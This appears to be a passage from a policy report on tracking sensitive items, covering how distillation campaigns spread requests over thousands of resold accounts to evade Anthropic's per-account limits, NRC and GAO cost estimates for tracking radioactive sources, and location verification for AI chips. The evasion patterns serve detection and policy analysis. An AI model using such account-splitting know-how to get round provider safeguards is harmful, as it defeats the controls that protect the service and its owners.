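A programmer who uses Claude all day could reach 690 exchanges within a few weeks. Anthropic would have had to limit each account to about 42 exchanges to hold 24,000 accounts to a total of 1 million, which would have cut off many ordinary customers. Small orders of chips present the same difficulty, except that opening an account costs much less than setting up a company.

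The number of exchanges per account varied around this average. Anthropic says that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which implies thousands of exchanges for each. A limit might have caught some of these accounts, but when Anthropic bans an account, the services that resell access replace it with a new one. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

A laboratory's records of its weights would not have helped either, because no file left its place. If each answer contained 2,000 tokens of four bytes each (an invented average), the answers would total about 130 gigabytes, roughly an eighth of the size of the trillion-parameter file. Sending out such answers is also the purpose of Anthropic's service.

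Anthropic says it identified the campaigns by patterns across accounts. Many accounts sent variations of the same request, aimed at the same narrow ability, and those it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and had coordinated timing. A single request of this kind looks harmless, but tens of thousands from hundreds of accounts are easier to recognise as one customer's work. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

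The control therefore needs a total for each real customer, but it is hard to work out which accounts belong to the same one. Anthropic has tightened its checks on the kinds of account that fraudsters most often used, such as education and start-up accounts, and has built tools to detect coordinated activity. It also shares technical signs of such campaigns with other AI companies and cloud providers. That should help, because the networks spread their requests between Anthropic's own service and outside clouds, so a total from any one service may be incomplete.

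At least one of these resellers mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, so even a complete total of its exchanges would include some that were not part of the campaign.

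## What does each approach cost, and when is tracking worth it?

Every control described so far takes money or time, or requires somebody to give up some secrecy. An AI company, for example, needs staff and software to work out which accounts belong to one customer. Few figures have been published. The most detailed come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose staff estimated in 2017 what it would cost to extend the US accounts of radioactive sources to category 3, the highest category that the national tracking system leaves out.

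### The price of tracking more radioactive sources

About 4,500 organisations hold licences for category 3 amounts, according to NRC's *Regulatory Impact Analysis of the Accrued Costs and Benefits of Options*. The ten-year totals below add the one-time cost of each measure to ten years of running costs:

| Measure for category 3 sources | One-time cost | Cost per year | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
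| Manufacturers and distributors verify buyers' licences | $4.4 million | $0.38 million | $8.2 million |
| Holders report their stock once a year | $4.9 million | $0.65 million | $11.4 million |
| All sellers verify buyers' licences | $5.6 million | $0.91 million | $14.7 million |
| Holders report each transaction by the next business day | $8.5 million | $1.08 million | $19.3 million |
| Sellers report before shipping, and software checks the buyer's limit | $9.1 million | $1.42 million | $23.3 million |
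| Background checks at the 1,550 organisations whose sources could add up to category 2 | $23.6 million | $10.05 million | $124.0 million |

Tracking each transaction would cost the average licence holder $764 at the start, mostly for opening an account and training, and $81 a year after that. Regulators would pay more than half of the total. Maintaining the enlarged computer system alone would cost $600,000 a year.

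Reporting before shipment would stop the kind of split purchase that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) arranged in its covert tests, because a pending delivery would count against the buyer's limit immediately. In 2016 NRC officials told GAO that licences were too complex to check automatically in this way. A year later NRC staff estimated that linking the two databases would cost $150,000. The whole scheme would cost about $4 million more over ten years than ordinary tracking, mostly because someone would have to copy state licences into the national database. These figures suggest that money was not the main obstacle, though they don't prove that the software could handle complicated licences.

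Honest users also worry about delay. Pillsbury, a law firm, warned that compulsory licence checks could slow transfers and significantly affect a company's business. The NRC estimated that an online check would take about seven minutes of a seller's time, not counting any wait for the regulator to answer. Waiting matters for iridium-192, which loses about 6% of its radioactivity in a week. Medical users also objected that the checks would raise the cost of care with no real benefit to security, according to the NRC's *Re-Evaluation of Category 3 Source Security and Accountability* (2017).

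### Paperwork and visits

Reporting can be cheap, as it is in the existing tracking system, which covers more than 77,000 sources in categories 1 and 2, according to the NRC. Licence holders spend 2,181 hours a year on 17,825 reports, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Asks*, a summary of a federal notice. That is about seven minutes per report. At the $51 an hour that the NRC assumed in 2017, the reports cost about $112,000 a year, or $1.45 per source.

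Physically checking the material costs far more than reporting on it. The NRC's 2026 proposal to end weekly checks on category 2 material would save about 700 licence holders $4,581 a year each, or $88 per check, according to PolicyRisk. The total saving, about $3.2 million a year, is nearly 30 times the cost of all the reports. This ratio is rough because the estimates come from different years. But a weekly check can reveal that a source is missing, which a report can't do if the holder believes it is still there.

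International nuclear safeguards also depend on visits. In 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, an average of about 2.3 per location, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities are still growing.

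Accounting by totals can be expensive too, especially when a balance doesn't close. At Tokai, the clean-up and new gloveboxes cost $100 million.

### Signals and inspectors for chips

Location signals are an unusually cheap way to follow individual items. IAPS estimated that a system based on signal delays would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, which is less than a dollar per chip if it covers a million chips. Chips already have the hardware to communicate, so NVIDIA would only need to issue a firmware update, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

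The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University found signals more cost-effective than physical inspections. It concluded that the best system would probably use signals for most checks and a small number of inspections. Infobae dates the finding to September 2026 and describes signals as the cheapest method in the Chip Security Act. The act's methods also include sworn statements by companies, but CSET's own summary compares costs only for signals and inspections. Signing a sworn statement costs almost nothing, though an honest company would have to count its chips first.

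The cost of signals also depends on the follow-up when a chip doesn't respond. In the earlier example, 2,000 of 100,000 chips were silent, including 500 that smugglers had taken. If a visit costs $2,000 per chip (an invented figure), visiting every silent chip would cost $4 million, several times the IAPS estimate for the whole system. Visiting 11 at random would cost $22,000 and very probably find at least one smuggled chip, but it would leave most of the silent chips unexplained. Avellar suggests video inspections as a cheaper follow-up, but they are easier to stage than a visit, and someone could even fake the video with AI.

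The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few people to make such visits. At a congressional hearing in February 2026, Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove said it had only 11 officers checking how exported goods are used abroad, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*. If 1,000 foreign data centres (an invented number) held controlled chips and each needed as many visits as an average nuclear location, each officer would have to make about 210 visits a year, or nearly one every working day. BIS also has other goods to check.

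David Peters, who leads export enforcement at BIS, told the same hearing that the agency had about $191 million in funding in fiscal 2025 and collected roughly $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. The difference between these figures doesn't measure how well enforcement prevents smuggling, because a fine shows that a violation happened and deterred smuggling brings in no money. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027. Avellar doubts that even this would be enough and favours checks that exporters or independent auditors could carry out, although BIS has no system for accrediting such auditors.

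Higher penalties would take fewer staff. Peters suggested they could start at four times the value of the illegal deal. If a smuggler had a one-in-four chance of having to pay, the expected penalty would equal the value of the deal, though a front company with no assets could still ignore the penalty.

### What the records give away

Records can also do harm. A plant's material balance may reveal to competitors how much it produces. A register of items lists locations and holders, so it might also show a thief which building to enter, which a material balance doesn't. The NRC therefore vets users of its source registry and makes them log in with a security token or one-time password, according to NRC's *Summary of Background Information that Informed the Category 3 Re-Evaluation*.

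Altering a register may be worse than stealing it. An insider who marks a working chip as destroyed removes the reason to look for it, and one who changes an address sends inspectors to the wrong place. Separate reports from the buyer and the seller make such tampering harder if both parties keep copies that the registry's staff cannot edit.

Another weakness of a registry that relies on secret keys in the chips is that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. Tee and Happel warn of this in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* and propose identifying chips by characteristics of their hardware instead. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. It would need testing on a much larger scale, because even 99.9% accuracy would mean about 1,000 mistakes in a single check of a million chips.

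How much the government learns depends on the design. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that the Chip Security Act protects privacy because companies would only have to detect and report possible diversion. But the June 2026 text also allows the Commerce Department to record each exported chip's location and user, so this protection would depend partly on the department choosing not to use that power. Inspections are also intrusive, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that governments may object to them on privacy and sovereignty grounds.

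The main costs compare as follows:

| Cost | Totals | Records of each item |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Measuring equipment, or a shared record of sales | Numbering, a register and user accounts |
| Each check | A stocktaking, or a comparison of sales records | Minutes for a report, much more for a visit |
| Staff | Measurement specialists and auditors | Registry staff and inspectors |
| Delay to honest users | Production may stop during a stocktaking | A sale may have to wait for approval |
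| False alarms | Measurement errors and material stuck in equipment | Typing errors, and chips that are broken or offline |
| Disclosure of secrets | Output and size of stock | Location and holder of each item |
| Stolen records | Reveal capacity | Show a thief where to look |
| Altered records | Can hide a loss of any size up to the false figure | Can make a particular item disappear |

### When tracking pays

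Tracking is worth its cost if:

N × c < (p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>) × H

N is the number of items and c is the yearly cost of tracking each one. The chance of a harmful diversion in a given year is p<sub>0</sub> without tracking and p<sub>1</sub> with it. H is the harm such a diversion would do, in money.

A government might be considering a register of 100,000 exported chips at $20 per chip per year. It expects tracking to lower the yearly chance of a diversion that does $500 million of harm from 5% to 3% (all invented figures):

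cost: 100,000 × $20 = $2 million

benefit: (0.05 − 0.03) × $500 million = $10 million

The register therefore gains $8 million a year. The result changes with the number of chips and the harm:

| Chips tracked | Gain if harm is $50 million | Gain if harm is $500 million | Gain if harm is $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −$1 million | $8 million | $98 million |
| 1 million | −$19 million | −$10 million | $80 million |
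| 10 million | −$199 million | −$190 million | −$100 million |

The cost per item matters as much as the harm. If tracking a million chips lowers the expected harm from a $500 million event by $10 million a year, it loses $10 million a year at $20 per chip but gains $9 million at $1 per chip. Software that can check a million chips almost as cheaply as a thousand therefore makes it practical to track much larger stocks than human inspectors could.

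### The dispute over category 3 sources

The same rule helps to explain why the NRC and GAO disagree about tracking category 3 sources. The version with a check before shipment would cost an average of $2.33 million a year over ten years. Dividing that by the damage from one dirty bomb gives the smallest fall in the yearly chance of an attack that would justify the cost:

| Damage from one attack | Fall in yearly chance needed | Same as preventing one attack every |
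|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 11.7 percentage points | 9 years |
| $156 million | 1.5 percentage points | 67 years |
| $1 billion | 0.23 percentage points | 430 years |
| $10 billion | 0.023 percentage points | 4,300 years |

The $20 million is an invented figure for a bomb that injures a few people, and it excludes damage to property and business. The $156 million is the cost of the 2019 accident at the University of Washington. GAO expects an attack with a category 3 quantity to cost billions.

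In 2017 the NRC staff recommended against tracking. They knew of no licence holder who had collected enough category 3 sources to make a category 2 quantity for malicious purposes, and their threat assessment, which is not public, did not support more controls. They considered existing rules adequate against theft from storage and noted that regulators already inspect licence holders. They also said that the tracking system could not block a sale, because sales are reported to it only afterwards.

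Some of these reasons are weak. Nobody tracks category 3 sources nationally, so someone could have accumulated them unnoticed. The cost analysis assumes that regulators inspect about a fifth of licence holders each year, which would give a fraudulent buyer plenty of time to disappear. Late reports are a problem only for ordinary tracking, and the staff had also priced a version that required reports before shipment.

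GAO's main objection is that the NRC leaves out economic damage. The National Nuclear Security Administration and a Department of Homeland Security office count it, and they run programmes to secure material that GAO says the NRC's rules leave vulnerable. If one attack would cost billions, the system would pay for itself by preventing one attack in several centuries, so GAO has the better argument on cost. But the NRC described the benefits only in words and did not estimate how much tracking would lower the chance of an attack.

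The commissioners responded to the staff in December 2021 by asking for a rule that would include licence checks, which went further than the staff had recommended, but they did not order tracking. That rule failed in the tied vote described earlier. As of March 2026 the NRC had not changed its position on tracking, according to GAO. The Securing our Radioactive Materials Act, a bill introduced in February 2025, would require the NRC to track category 3 sources and consider economic damage, but a year later the bill had not left its first committee.

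### Tracking only the most dangerous items

A government can track only the items that pose the most risk. In the earlier example, tracking a million chips at $20 each cost more than it was worth. Suppose 50,000 of those chips are so powerful that they account for 80% of the expected harm. If tracking works equally well on all chips, tracking only those 50,000 keeps $8 million of the $10 million benefit and cuts the cost from $20 million to $1 million.

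The government can watch the other 950,000 chips more cheaply. It might spend $500,000 a year comparing sales totals with data-centre capacity and $300,000 checking 300 chips at random (these figures are also invented). If 1% of the chips are missing, those 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, provided that fakes cannot pass.

| Scheme | Yearly cost | Yearly benefit | Net gain |
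|---|---|---|---|
| Track all million chips | $20 million | $10 million | −$10 million |
| Track the 50,000 most powerful | $1 million | $8 million | $7 million |
| Track those, and use totals and random checks for the rest | $1.8 million | $8–10 million | $6.2–8.2 million |

If the totals and random checks deter smugglers as well as tracking would, the mixed scheme gives the same protection for less than a tenth of the cost. The totals and checks are worth adding if they give at least 40% of the protection that tracking the other chips would.

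The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* recommends a similar approach to chip security, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips. The NRC likewise tracks only sources in the top two of the IAEA's five categories. The threshold for tracking is hard to set because smugglers may switch to chips just below it. If six or seven untracked chips can replace one tracked chip, some of the $8 million benefit will be lost. Totals help here because they would show a sudden rise in orders for the weaker chips.

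### Where the formula misleads

The reduction in the chance of diversion is the most important number in the formula and usually the least certain. A government can count its chips and ask suppliers for a price, but it can only guess how much tracking would lower that chance. If tracking lowered it by 0.2 percentage points in the first example instead of 2, the yearly benefit would fall from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than the register costs. A safer method is to calculate the smallest reduction that would justify the cost, as in the table for radioactive sources, and then judge whether tracking could plausibly achieve it.

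The formula also treats diversion as a single event with a fixed harm. Losing one chip hardly matters, while losing 50,000 might give a buyer a new capability, so the harm can rise much faster than the number of items. A serious analysis would use several sizes of loss, each with its own probability.

Judging measures one at a time can also mean rejecting two that might pass the test together. The NRC staff objected that tracking category 3 sources without verifying licences would not stop buyers from exceeding their limits. Verification alone does not show what a buyer already holds.

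Finally, tracking often protects people other than those who pay for it. Licence holders would have paid about $3.4 million of the initial cost of tracking category 3 sources, while a city would bear most of the damage from a dirty bomb. A company that compares only its own costs and benefits will therefore tend to track too little, and an agency that doesn't count economic damage may require too little tracking.
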